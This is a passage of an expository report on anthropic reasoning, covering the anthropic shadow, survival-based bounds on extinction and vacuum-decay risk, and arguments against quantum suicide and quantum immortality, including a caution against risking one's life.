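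Survival still counts as evidence in the third and fourth rows, so neither restores the shadow. In a single line, someone in the first generation who uses self-sampling favours the higher risk by 37 to 1, because of the doomsday argument. By generation 100 she would favour the lower risk by 6,700 to 1. Her odds have shifted by a factor of about 250,000, which is more than ordinary updating would shift them. With very many lines, she starts at 100 to 1 for the higher risk and then changes her odds by a factor of 1.11 per generation, as an ordinary Bayesian would. She favours the higher risk until generation 46.

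Crisford had already described the result of self-sampling as the naive estimate plus the doomsday argument. Someone who accepts that argument has a reason to be more pessimistic than the geological record suggests, namely that a safe future would contain a great many people. This reason would apply equally if the record contained every fatal event.

### The reference class that brings the shadow back

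The last row of the table does restore it. Of a million lines, about 30 reach generation 100 at the higher risk and about 906,000 at the lower. But if the reference class contains only people in generation 100, everyone in it is in generation 100 under both hypotheses. An observer there will then treat her survival as uninformative, as Ćirković and colleagues would have her do.

Crisford found that he needed to assume both that there are very many inhabited planets and that the reference class includes only observers at the same point in history. He has no great objection to the first assumption, but the second seems arbitrary to him, and he doubts that anyone could apply it outside a toy model. The class would have to include aliens, and it isn't clear whether "the same point in history" would mean 4.5 billion years into their planet's development, 3.7 billion years into the history of life,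 or 100,000 years into the use of language.

He also argues against the anthropic shadow by quoting Bostrom's own standard from *Anthropic Bias*, that conclusions drawn from observation selection effects are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of reference class. Bostrom faulted the doomsday argument for relying on a very inclusive class. The anthropic shadow also depends on the choice, because it needs a very exclusive class. Ćirković and colleagues do not propose such a class, and they present the bias as a consequence of Bayes' formula and our existence.

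Restricting the reference class by date causes another problem. Suppose one person lives through the interval between generations 99 and 100 and knows in advance that the line may end. Before the interval, she can work out that survival would favour the lower risk. Afterwards, she joins a new reference class in which everyone has survived, so she must ignore that evidence. A bookmaker could then exploit her as he could the prisoner who conditions on his survival. *Anthropically Blind* (2023) makes a similar objection, calling the anthropic shadow reflectively inconsistent. An agent that reasons this way would not endorse its reasoning if it considered it in advance.

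### Work since Thomas's paper

People still use the idea of an anthropic shadow. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Anthropic shadow*, last edited in 2022, states as fact that observed frequencies underestimate the risk of extinction, although it also links to Crisford and Thomas. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) accepts the idea for the sake of argument and applies it to world politics. A commenter objects that readers are accepting magic because it has a new name.

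*Antropocentric Bias*, a 2025 philosophy paper, rejects the assumption that observers are special and argues that philosophers have mistaken reasoning about our own existence, an ordinary problem of inference, for a unique one. It argues that unless observers have some special metaphysical status, there is no reason to treat them differently from any other physical pattern. If that is right, we should reason about Crisford's blue sky and Jack's survival in the same way.

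Researchers in other fields still disagree about whether existence counts as evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) asks whether the existence of life supports the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. One reply it considers is that we could only ever have observed a world with life in it. The paper accepts that this explains why nobody observes a lifeless world, but denies that it explains why there is a world with life to observe. It says the rest of its argument depends on rejecting the view that this selection effect settles the matter.

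*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes a method called Full Indexical Conditioning for questions about life on other planets. The reasoner conditions on their own existence as a particular observer, and on having been selected from a pool of observers whose data could have been analysed instead. The method is closely related to self-sampling and gives the same answer about whether life is more abundant around small, cool stars or stars like the Sun. For eruption rates, its answer would presumably depend on the pool. Survival would remain strong evidence for a low rate if the pool included observers from every generation, but the anthropic shadow would return if it included only observers from planets as old as ours.

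## Bounding extinction and vacuum decay from the fact that we are here

Jack could estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt because life on his planet had survived some eruptions and he could count their traces. If an event always kills, a survivor can count only the years in which it hasn't happened. Researchers have tried to use those years to put upper limits on the risks of natural human extinction and vacuum decay without being misled by their own survival.

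### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bounds the total risk of human extinction from all natural causes. It uses the age of our species, about 200,000 years based on fossils from Ethiopia, because humans have survived unknown hazards as well as known ones for that long. Adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards would leave out any hazard nobody has thought of.

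They assume a constant extinction rate of μ per year. The chance that humanity lasts at least t years, which is also the likelihood of μ given that it has done so, is

likelihood of μ = e^(−μt)

Over 200,000 years, a rate of 10^-8 gives a likelihood of 0.998 and a rate of 7 × 10^-5 gives slightly less than one in a million. The record therefore favours the lower rate by about a million to one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000. If they rule out only rates that the record disfavours by ten to one, the limit is one in 87,000, in which they have modest confidence. Older starting points give tighter limits:

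| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual risk at 10 to 1 | Annual risk at a million to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Thomas notes that a strong enough prior for a high rate could outweigh these ratios. The likelihood is highest at a rate of zero, as it was for the agent with an unknown but constant risk, so the record can give only an upper bound on the risk.

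The ceiling covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear war. John F. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and one in two. They calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction from nuclear war that year was at least one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes together.

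### The time it takes to produce an observer

Early humans could not date fossils. If that ability took a long time to develop, then everyone who can estimate the extinction rate this way will find that their species has already survived a long time, even if the rate is high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this effect. They call the ability to collect and analyse such data "observerhood", and they replace the ordinary likelihood with a survival-conditioned likelihood, which is the chance that the species lasts t years, given that it lasts long enough to reach observerhood.

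In their first model, observerhood arrives by chance at a constant rate, as it might if language came from a single lucky mutation. If that rate is high, the new likelihood is almost the same as the old one. If it is so low that observers would normally take billions of years to appear, the likelihood becomes

(1 + μt) × e^(−μt)

The extra factor favors high extinction rates, but it only raises the limit at a million to one from one in 14,000 to one in 12,000.

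The correction is small because, when the extinction rate is high, any species that produces observers must do so early. Suppose humans typically go extinct after 1,000 years but typically take a million years to produce observers. The few species that produce observers in time will do so after about 1,000 years on average, since the slower ones are already extinct. Their scientists would find about 1,000 years of history rather than 200,000. So even after we condition on there being observers, a long record is surprising if the extinction rate is high.

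Two further models behave the same way unless they make early observers extremely improbable. In one, observers become more likely to arise over time, and in the other, their emergence requires several steps.

### When observers need the whole 200,000 years

The last model removes chance altogether. Observerhood takes a fixed time τ, and no species can reach it sooner. The survival-conditioned likelihood is then

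e^(−μ(t − τ))

Only the years since observers appeared count. If τ is 190,000 years, 10,000 are left, and the limit at a million to one weakens from one in 14,000 a year to about one in 720. If τ is the full 200,000 years, the exponent is zero and the likelihood is 1 for every rate. A one-in-ten chance of extinction every year then fits the record exactly as well as a chance of one in a hundred million, so we learn nothing about μ from the 200,000 years.

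Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model as implausible. At an extinction rate of 10^-4 a year, a species has a chance of e^(−20), or about one in 485 million, of lasting 200,000 years. (They give one in 200 million.) Anyone who explains our record of survival by such a rate must accept that something this improbable happened, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ask why it could not have been a scientist appearing unusually early instead.

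A species' long history can be evidence against a high extinction rate even if very few species could have developed science sooner. Suppose one human-like species in ten million develops science after 10,000 years and all the others take 200,000. At an extinction rate of 10^-4 per year, the fast species that survive to do science would outnumber the slow ones by about 18 to 1. A scientist whose species has a 200,000-year history would then have good evidence against that rate, even after conditioning on her own existence.

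The direct evidence for early observers is weaker. Modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of art and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take this as a sign that development could have gone much faster. It shows that the timing varied by more than 100,000 years from place to place. But dating fossils takes much more knowledge than making art, and no human group is known to have dated fossils early.

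They also compare their limits with records that are little affected by the fact that we survived. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, which we can measure whether or not the species is alive today. Fossil estimates for mammals run as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for a single species. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million. If human ancestors had survived Toba only by extraordinary luck, we might also expect to see the damage in their relatives, but most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time. Someone who gives our survival no weight as evidence can still use these figures, provided they accept that humans face roughly the same risks as other species.

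### The date the Earth formed

Vacuum decay leaves no comparable records. If the vacuum of space is only temporarily stable, a bubble of a more stable state could form somewhere and destroy whatever it reached. The bubble would expand at the speed of light, so no signal from it could reach us before the bubble itself.

Physicists considered the possibility because some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York could set off such a decay, or produce a black hole or a "strangelet" (a lump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself). A commissioned report concluded that if collisions could do any of this, collisions between cosmic rays would almost certainly have done it already. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, the extended version of their note on natural catastrophes, that the Earth's long survival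 does not even rule out a typical region of space being sterilised every 10,000 years.

They looked for a fact about the Earth that could have been different and still left someone to observe it, and they chose the date the Earth formed. Every observer lives on a planet that has survived, but some of those planets formed early in the universe's history and others late.

Let τ now be the average time before a catastrophe, in billions of years. A planet that forms at time t_p after the Big Bang and has observers t_o later must have escaped for the whole of that time, which has probability

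e^(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) = e^(−t_p/τ) × e^(−t_o/τ)

Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve, but this doesn't matter here, because the second factor doesn't depend on the date of formation and so cancels. The distribution of formation dates that observers find is therefore the distribution for all habitable planets, weighted by e^(−t_p/τ). For example, suppose one planet formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang and another formed 9 billion years after it, and both are equally likely to produce observers if nothing destroys them first. Observers are then 1.5 times as likely to appear on the older planet if τ is 10 billion years, and 55 times as likely if τ is 1 billion years.

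The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be unusually late if catastrophes were frequent. Tegmark and Bostrom used an existing estimate of when habitable planets formed to calculate how often an observer would find a formation date at least that late, given τ, the mean time to a catastrophe. They rule out τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, below 1.6 billion at 99% and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%. Assuming that nature produces the dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, they put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion a year.

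The method still uses survival, since it compares planets by their chances of lasting. But it assumes that an observer is on a planet that lasted, so the only open question is which one. This lets it put a limit on τ, even though its designers hold that the Earth's survival alone cannot do so.

### Kent's objection

Tegmark and Bostrom applied their limit to several kinds of catastrophe besides vacuum decay. Within days, the physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent 2005) that the argument was fundamentally mistaken, because frequent planet-destroying catastrophes do not imply that most civilisations arose much earlier than ours. He withdrew the comment two days later and promised a revised version, but his objection can still be checked against the formula.

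The argument depends on the factor e^(−t_p/τ), which is the chance of escaping catastrophe before the planet forms. This factor doesn't apply if the catastrophe can strike only an existing planet, as with a strangelet that destroys planets. The chance of escaping until observers appear is then just e^(−t_o/τ), which is the same for early and late planets. Observers are therefore no more likely to appear on the older planet in the example, whatever τ is. They would find the same spread of formation dates in a dangerous universe as in a safe one, so the Earth's formation date would not be evidence about τ.

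The inference therefore holds only for catastrophes that also prevent later planets from forming or from ever supporting life. Vacuum decay does this because the bubble destroys the whole region where they would have formed. An asteroid impact, a nearby supernova, a gamma-ray burst, or a black hole or strangelet that consumes a single planet does not, since new planets can still form afterwards. Hostile robots that colonise space, another danger on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, would count only if they stayed and stopped life from arising on later planets.

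Tegmark and Bostrom had partly allowed for this. They said their limit applied to black holes and strangelets if a destroyed planet released particles that set off a chain reaction around it. Otherwise, they proposed relying on the fact that no other planet in the solar system has been converted. This evidence is a sound replacement because we could have survived the loss of Mars. If the seven other planets have each run the same risk independently for 4.6 billion years, their survival puts τ above about 10.7 billion years at 95% confidence, without relying on the Earth's age.

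### Putting the survival back in

Thomas criticizes both calculations, as he does the anthropic shadow, for assuming that observers arose and leaving out how unlikely that would be if the danger were great.

For human extinction, the full evidence is that the species has lasted 200,000 years and that observers have appeared within that time. If the time observers take doesn't depend on the extinction rate, the probability of both is

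P(observers appear within t years, if the species survives) × e^(−μt)

The first factor is the same for every μ, so it cancels when we compare rates. That leaves the naive likelihood, and the record again favours 10^-8 over 7 × 10^-5 by about a million to one. This holds even if observers need all 200,000 years. In that case the conditioned likelihood is 1 for every rate, but the chance of lasting long enough to have observers at all is e^(−μτ), and multiplying the two gives e^(−μt).

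The same step works for vacuum decay. The full evidence is that the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, that observers took about another 4.6 billion years to appear, and that no bubble has reached us in all 13.7 billion years. Only the last depends on τ, so the full likelihood is proportional to e^(−13.7/τ). This factor falls to 5% when τ is 13.7 / ln 20, or about 4.6 billion years, which Thomas gives as 4.5. The formation-date method gave 2.5 billion years at the same level.

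| Confidence level | Lower limit on τ from the formation date | Lower limit on τ counting survival |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.6 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

The two methods differ by less than a factor of two here, but for human extinction one can give near certainty while the other gives complete ignorance. Tegmark and Bostrom found other evidence to replace what they had discarded, but the fixed-time model provides no such replacement.

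Counting our survival as evidence constrains slower decay rates much less. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) considers a universe that decays before random fluctuations can produce an endless supply of short-lived observers. The slowest decay rate that would prevent this supply implies about seven expected deaths per century in a population of 7 billion, which corresponds to a τ of about 100 billion years. Our existence 13.7 billion years after the Big Bang favours a permanently stable vacuum over that rate by only about 1.15 to 1. According to the paper, observations made late enough would nevertheless be strong evidence against such decay, though never proof. To reach odds of 20 to 1, someone would have to be alive about 300 billion years after the Big Bang.

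### What a defender of conditioning can answer

Thomas's multiplication is correct, so a defender has to dispute what the evidence is. The naive likelihood is the chance that *this* species or *this* region of space survives. But if there are enough other species or regions, some will survive whatever the rate of catastrophe, and their inhabitants will be the ones asking about it. On that view, we have learned only that somebody survived somewhere, as with the person who grew from one of a million eggs.

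*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) works through the case of the origin of life. Life arises at each of M sites with the same unknown probability. Under one of the rules the paper examines, an observer who finds life at her own site learns something about that probability when M is one, but nothing when M is very large. The paper calls the first result somewhat remarkable, because she could never have observed her own absence.

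The evidence weakens quickly as the number of sites grows. Suppose the probability of life at each site is either 1% or 10%, and we learn only that at least one site has it. With one site, this favours 10% by ten to one. With ten sites the odds are 6.8 to 1, with a hundred they are 1.6 to 1, and with a thousand they are almost even.

How well the answer works therefore depends on how many trials there were. At an extinction rate of 10^-4 per year, about one species in 485 million would last 200,000 years. A large universe might contain that many human-like species, and if it does, we should expect a few to survive that long. The answer is much harder to defend for a vacuum that typically decays after 10,000 years, because the chance that a region lasts 13.7 billion years would be about one in 10^595,000. Unless the universe has roughly that many separate regions, observers would be very unlikely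 to exist under this hypothesis, and our existence is strong evidence against it.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* gives a more systematic version of this answer. It compares our evidence to the output of a simulation. If no beings arise, the output is that there were none. If some do, the output is the details of one chosen at random. A hypothesis becomes less probable if it implies that anyone's existence was unlikely, or that observers like us are a small share of those who exist. It doesn't become less probable merely because it implies that few planets survive.

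If a defender adopts this approach, our long record of survival may become evidence for a high extinction rate, when she wanted it to be neutral. Suppose there are very many human-like species, each needs exactly 190,000 years to produce observers, and the draw includes everyone who lives after that. If the extinction rate is high, nearly all observers live soon after the threshold, as we do at 200,000 years. If it is low, most live millions of years later. With equal numbers of people in every year, our date favours an annual extinction rate of 7 × 10^-5 over one of 10^-8 by about 3,500 to 1. This is the doomsday argument again. To get back to neutrality, she needs the same narrow reference class that restored the anthropic shadow.

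She could also point out that Thomas's comparison with an observer on Mars is harder to apply to vacuum decay. A bubble that destroyed the Earth would soon destroy Mars too, so the observer would have to be somewhere the bubble could never reach, with no way of learning what had happened here. Thomas can reply that the observer is only a device for asking what the evidence supports and doesn't have to be physically possible. But this will persuade only people who already agree that it makes no difference who is observing.

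Her most practical answer is that a safety argument shouldn't rely on a disputed principle. Anyone who counts survival as evidence will accept that τ is above 2.5 billion years, since their own limit is higher, but someone who doesn't count it needn't accept the higher limit. A physicist who has to reassure the public about a collider may therefore prefer the weaker limit, and loses little by it, because even if τ were exactly 2.5 billion years, the chance of vacuum decay in the next century would be about one in 25 million.

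## Quantum suicide and the inference to immortality

Taking survival as given requires very many regions of space, so that observers survive somewhere however great the danger. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics provides something similar, because it holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. Some physicists and philosophers have inferred that a person who faces a quantum risk of death will always find that they survived. Most recent discussions reject this inference, including those by people who accept many worlds. Neither the inference nor anything else in the debate gives anyone a reason to risk their life.

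### Many worlds

Hugh Everett proposed the many-worlds interpretation in 1957. A particle can be in a superposition of two states, such as spin up and spin down, and the Schrödinger equation describes how the superposition changes over time. On older accounts, a measurement makes the superposition collapse at random into one of the two states. Everett dropped the collapse and applied the equation to everything, including the person who makes the measurement. After the measurement, she sees "up" in one branch and "down" in another. *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared* explains that the branches never interact again because their surroundings now differ. Each branch has a weight, which is the squared size of a number called its amplitude. By the Born rule, this weight equals the probability of the same result on the collapse accounts.

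### The thought experiment

Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, asked whether any experiment could distinguish many worlds from collapse theories. He could think of only one. A subject goes through a series of trials, and in each, a quantum measurement with two equally likely results determines whether she dies at once or is unharmed. If measurements cause collapse, her chance of surviving ten trials is 1/1024. If many worlds is true, she is certain to survive all ten in some branch, which has a weight of 1/1024. Tegmark held that in this branch she could reject collapse at a confidence level of 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9%.

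He added that she could never convince anyone else. In almost all the branches, by weight, her assistant sees her die.

The idea is older than Tegmark's paper. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, thinks the physicist Euan Squires may have published the first mention of it in 1986. Everett may have believed in quantum immortality, the stronger idea that his consciousness would follow a path that avoided death at every branching. *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023) quotes a biography that attributes this belief to him.

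*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* separates two inferences. The first is that the subject's past survival is evidence for many worlds. The second is that the subject should expect to survive in the future. A person can accept either without the other.

### Does survival confirm many worlds?

Suppose the subject gave the many-worlds interpretation a probability of 10% before the trials and is alive after ten of them. Her conclusion depends on how she describes what she has learned. A successor here is a person in a later branch who remembers being her.

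| What she counts as her evidence | Likelihood if there is collapse | Likelihood on many worlds | Her belief in many worlds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some successor of mine survives | 1/1024 | 1 | 99.1% |
| I am in a surviving branch | 1/1024 | 1/1024 | 10% |

The philosopher David Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, defends many worlds but rejects quantum suicide as a way of confirming it. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, he argues that the survivor knows that she herself survived, as well as that someone did, and that many worlds makes her own survival no more likely than collapse does.

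A bystander gains no evidence either way. Under both collapse and many worlds, she has a 1/1024 chance of seeing the subject alive after ten trials and a 1023/1024 chance of seeing the subject dead. If she could count survival as evidence for many worlds because some successor of hers was certain to see it, then anyone who watched ten harmless quantum measurements could also confirm many worlds. Whatever sequence of results they saw had a 1/1024 chance if there is collapse, and was certain to appear in some branch if there isn't.

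*Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* objects to such likelihoods for this reason. In a large enough universe, nearly every observation occurs somewhere, so if we only require a theory to predict that our observations occur somewhere, they hardly affect what we believe. The paper proposes that the probabilities a theory assigns to all possible observations should add up to one.

A defender of Tegmark can accept this rule and still distinguish the deadly trials from the harmless ones. Ten harmless measurements leave successors who have seen 1,024 different sequences, so the probability has to be shared among them, whereas the successors of ten deadly measurements have all seen the same sequence. As with the million eggs, the question is then whether the evidence is that this particular one survived or that at least one did. A prisoner who faces a firing squad can settle it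 by identifying himself before the shots. The subject can also identify herself before the trials, but under the many-worlds interpretation this doesn't pick out one of the later branches, because she has successors in more than one of them.

### Who the survivor is

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that Papineau's answer requires a particular view of personal identity. On a view associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, being the same person over time is only a matter of continuity of memory and character. After the trials, only the survivor has that continuity with the subject, so she learns nothing more from "I am the survivor" than from "there is a survivor".

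David Lewis gave a different account, in which there were many people all along, exactly alike until their branches diverged. The survivor then learns which of them she was, and this is improbable enough to block the inference to many worlds. But this account requires that something beyond her body and memories distinguished her from the others before the first trial. People who like many worlds because it adds nothing to the Schrödinger equation are usually reluctant to add such a fact.

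*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* finds the same pattern of argument in a dispute about fine-tuning. The philosopher Roger White objects that the existence of many universes makes it more likely that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. Anyone who explains fine-tuning with a multiverse has to reject White's objection, and the paper contends that they must then reject Papineau's too.

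Mallah reaches Papineau's conclusion by counting people instead. If 200 people out of 10 billion go through a single trial, about 100 survive, whether or not the universe branches. The chance that a given person is one of these survivors is about one in 100 million on either theory, so finding that you are one is not evidence for many worlds.

He grants an exception if the subject is the only observer who ever exists and she lives for a long time after many trials. Her survival would then support many worlds, because without them there would probably have been nobody left to observe anything.

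The exception is very narrow. If we treat the subject as a random draw from everyone alive after ten trials, and there is nobody else, her survival favours many worlds by 1,024 to 1. Adding one other person, who was never in danger, reduces the ratio to about 2. Under collapse, the subject has a 1/1024 chance of surviving and is then one of two people, so the likelihood is 1/2048. Under many worlds, her surviving branch has a weight of 1/1024 against the other person's full weight of 1, so the likelihood is 1/1025. With nine other people the ratio is about 1.1, and with billions it is so close to 1 that she learns nothing about the theory from surviving.

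### Deleting the branches without an observer

The inference about the future needs a further step. After ten trials, branches with a total weight of 1023/1024 contain no living subject, and 1/1024 is left. To conclude that she should be certain of surviving, we have to delete the branches in which she is dead and rescale what remains:

(1/1024) / (1/1024) = 1

The Schrödinger equation keeps the branches in which the observer dies. The certainty of survival comes entirely from choosing to count only the branches in which the observer lives, and it would be the same if those branches had a total weight of one in a trillion.

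The same operation turns a deadly hypothesis into its safe counterpart. Someone who reasons this way therefore uses the safe counterpart to predict their own future and the deadly hypothesis to predict what a bystander will see.

David Lewis argued for the deletion in *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, a 2001 lecture published in 2004. *Expecting Immortality* (2007) quotes him as saying that nobody should expect to any degree to experience being dead, "because there is no such experience". According to a University of Manchester summary, he concluded that we should ignore the branches in which we die, form our expectations over the others, and so expect to live for ever if there are no collapses. He also thought that repeated survival would be excellent evidence for the no-collapse view.

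Lewis thought this was bad news. Someone who survives an accident or illness in one branch need not recover in it, and injuries and losses would build up over an endless life. He saw this as a reason to hope, but not to believe, that the theory was false.

*Expecting Immortality* replies that I can expect to have no further experiences without expecting to experience being dead. In its example, a person splits into two, one of whom dies almost immediately. If that one is conscious for a moment before dying, the original person's expectations should include that moment, followed by nothing. It would be strange if shrinking the moment to zero meant that the original person should be certain of surviving.

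### Papineau on probability and value

Papineau's *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* responds to the philosopher Peter J. Lewis, who argued in 2000 that a theory closely related to many worlds has absurd implications for decisions about life and death. Papineau thinks the argument depends on whether an agent should weigh all outcomes or only those that leave a successor, and he finds no good reason to exclude outcomes that leave none.

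One possible reason is that only experiences matter, so an outcome without any can be ignored. Papineau replies that if an outcome is valuable because it contains my future experiences, then an outcome without them is worth less, and I should take that loss into account even if nobody suffers from it. The same reasoning would also apply if there were only one world, but nobody concludes from it that an ordinary risk of death is harmless.

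Another possible reason is that the survivor will rightly be certain of having survived. Papineau calls it premature to apply that certainty before the event, when branches in which the person dies still have half of the weight.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* denies that there are any chances that should guide the subject's expectations beforehand, since everything possible happens on the many-worlds view. It distinguishes what will happen from which futures she will find herself in, and holds that the second question assumes she has a successor. Survival is then certain, but only because the question assumes it. Working out what I will see tomorrow if I wake up tells me nothing about how likely I am to wake up.

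The paper concludes that the two sides disagree about which question a person should care about, and that no objective fact settles this. It favors the second question. But if the two sides disagree only about that, they agree about the weight of the branches in which the subject dies, and quantum immortality is not a discovery about how likely anyone is to live.

### Declining measure

Mallah's main objection is that the argument relies on a proportion where it should use an amount. He calls the amount of consciousness that has a given experience the measure of that experience, and he takes it to be proportional to the weight of the branch. The measure of the subject's conscious life halves with each trial. After ten trials, survival can look certain because all the remaining measure belongs to a survivor, but only 1/1024 of the original measure remains.

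He illustrates this with an ordinary universe so large that it contains many planets with exact copies of the same person. If every copy faces an even chance of death, half of them die. The survivors gain nothing from this, and their existence is no comfort to a copy who is about to find out which half he is in.

Suppose the unlucky copies take several minutes to die. Something terrible is clearly happening to them. The survivors end up exactly as they would have if the deaths had been instantaneous, so a faster death can't be what allows someone to escape the disaster.

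The total measure could stay the same only if the survivors' consciousness increased whenever somebody died in another branch. Mallah sees no reason to believe this, since nothing in the survivors' own branch has changed. He thinks people picture a consciousness that follows one branch, picked at random from those that continue, but no such thing exists in the many-worlds interpretation.

### Ordinary deaths

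Tegmark doesn't conclude that people are immortal. In a comment that Mallah reproduces, he says the argument works only if death depends on a genuinely quantum event and comes before the person could become aware of it. Ordinary deaths don't meet these conditions. Most people lose awareness gradually as they die, so at each stage the person has a slightly less aware successor, and there is no branch to delete.

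The condition about awareness matters because of how Tegmark treats probability. Suppose somebody moves a sleeping observer to one of two identical rooms, depending on a quantum measurement. When she wakes up, she should give each room a probability of 50%, because she is already in one of them and doesn't know which. Similarly, a person who has a moment between the measurement and its effect should give a probability of 50% to being in the fatal branch. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* doubts that there is always such a definite moment, and gives vacuum decay as a realistic case without one.

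Mallah agrees that people aren't immortal but rejects Tegmark's explanation. There is nearly always some branch in which a dying person recovers, and their slow decline in other branches doesn't prevent that. If deleting branches were legitimate, the person could still expect to recover, even after the last trace of awareness had disappeared in the other branches. The better explanation is that the branches in which the person is fully conscious have less and less weight.

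### Ordinary ages

Mallah also argues against quantum immortality from the fact that we are not extremely old. If people lived forever without any loss of measure, a normal lifespan would contain a vanishing share of their conscious moments, and the chance of finding oneself within it would be zero. Tegmark grants that if the argument for immortality were flawless, he "should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet".

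The argument also has some force against long but finite lives. The first century of a 10,000-year life is 1% of it, so someone who finds that they are 40 has evidence that favours a life of 100 years over one of 10,000 by 100 to 1.

This argument seems to give a living person direct evidence of being mortal, which the general argument about mortality ruled out. It adds the assumption that one's present moment is a random draw from all the moments of one's life. A longer life then makes any particular early moment less probable, so some observations are more probable under the deadly hypothesis than under the safe one. This is the doomsday argument applied to a single person, and the self-indication assumption again cancels it. Someone who rejects the random-draw assumption can still accept Mallah's argument about declining measure, which doesn't depend on it.

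### Why this is no reason to risk one's life

Suppose the subject values the rest of her life at 100, and someone offers her a benefit that would raise this to 110 if she survives one trial. If she counts every branch, the offer is worth half of 110, or 55, so accepting it would lose her nearly half of what she has. The offer looks like a gain of 10 only if she ignores the branches in which she dies, and no physical theory implies that she should.

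If there is collapse, the experimenter has an even chance of dying, and nothing of her continues elsewhere. If many worlds is true, she loses half of her future, by weight, and the other half doesn't improve as a result. On both theories, the people who love her have the same even chance of losing her. She wouldn't gain knowledge by surviving either, because in a world with other people her survival is at best very disputed evidence about physics.

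Mallah says he wrote his paper partly because some people had considered acting on the idea. Anyone drawn to it because they are thinking about ending their life should talk to someone they trust, a doctor, or a crisis line.

### The Bayesian survivor

A person who accepts many worlds and ignores the branches in which they die is certain before the first trial that they will survive it, however dangerous they think it is. A Bayesian who counts survival as evidence can become nearly as confident, but only after surviving many trials, and only if their prior allows that the trials may be harmless. The table shows how confident each is of surviving the next trial. The Bayesian considers two hypotheses, that the risk of death in each trial is 1/2 or that it is zero, and starts out either undecided between them or 99% sure that the risk is 1/2.

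| Trials survived | Deleting fatal branches | Bayesian, 50% sure they are deadly | Bayesian, 99% sure they are deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 83.3% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 98.5% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.95% | 95.6% |

AIXI, too, comes to predict with a safe hypothesis only after surviving the dangers that count against the deadly one.

The two kinds of confidence also involve different beliefs about the trials. After ten trials, the Bayesian expects to live because the trials are probably harmless, perhaps due to faulty equipment, and a bystander with the same prior agrees. The believer in immortality may think the trials are as deadly as ever, with an even chance that a bystander will see the believer die in the next one.

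Suppose both initially give a fault a 1% probability. After ten survived trials, the Bayesian gives it about 91%. The believer in immortality still gives it 1%, because they were certain they would find themselves alive with or without a fault. If somebody else took the next trial, the Bayesian would give them about a 4% chance of dying, and the believer would give them about a 50% chance.

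## An agent that sees others die and survives its own accidents

Someone who expects quantum immortality can watch any number of other people die and still expect to survive. Most of us learn from other people's deaths that we will die too, but that inference requires a prior that links other people's risk to our own. Calculations in this section without a named source are this report's own.

### Learning from a companion

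Suppose the agent that gives even odds to a death risk of 0.1 per step and a risk of zero now has a companion, and is sure that they both face the same risk. If the companion dies, the risk can't be zero, so the probability the agent assigns to being mortal rises from 50% to 100%. Its own survival could never have produced this increase.

Now suppose the agent is slightly less sure that it and its companion face the same risk. It gives 50% to a world where nobody dies, 49.5% to a world where everyone has a risk of 0.1, and 0.5% to a world where everyone except the agent has that risk. The companion's death rules out the first world and raises the agent's belief in its own mortality from 49.5% to about 99%. But the odds between the other two worlds stay at 99 to 1. The world in which only the agent is exempt is the safe counterpart of the world in which everyone is mortal, and a million more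 deaths of others would not change the odds between them.

### A hundred others

In a larger group, the agent can also learn how high the risk is. Suppose it thinks every risk between zero and one equally likely, and from a safe place it watches 100 others for one step. Ten die. Its estimate of the risk is then

(10 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 0.108

If the agent joins the people it has seen, believes it faces the same risk, and survives 20 steps, its estimate of that risk falls to 11/122, or 0.090. Its 20 steps lower the estimate as much as 20 more people surviving one step each would. The earlier agent, which had seen nobody else, estimated its risk at 0.045 after surviving 20 steps.

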